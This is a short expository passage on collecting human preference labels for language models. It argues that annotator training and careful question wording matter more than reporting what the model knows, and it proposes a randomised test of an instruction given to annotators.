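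When thousands of annotators compare a language model's answers, training them and wording the questions carefully are more suitable than reporting what the model knows. Each annotator sees only a small part of the data, and the model keeps learning from everyone else's labels, so a report could soon be out of date. Developers may also reuse the labels to train a different model. An answer tailored to what the first model knew at the time could mislead the next, whereas a literal answer would keep its meaning. Developers could therefore ask annotators to judge each pair as if the model had learned nothing from earlier comparisons, and test this instruction by giving it to a random half of them.
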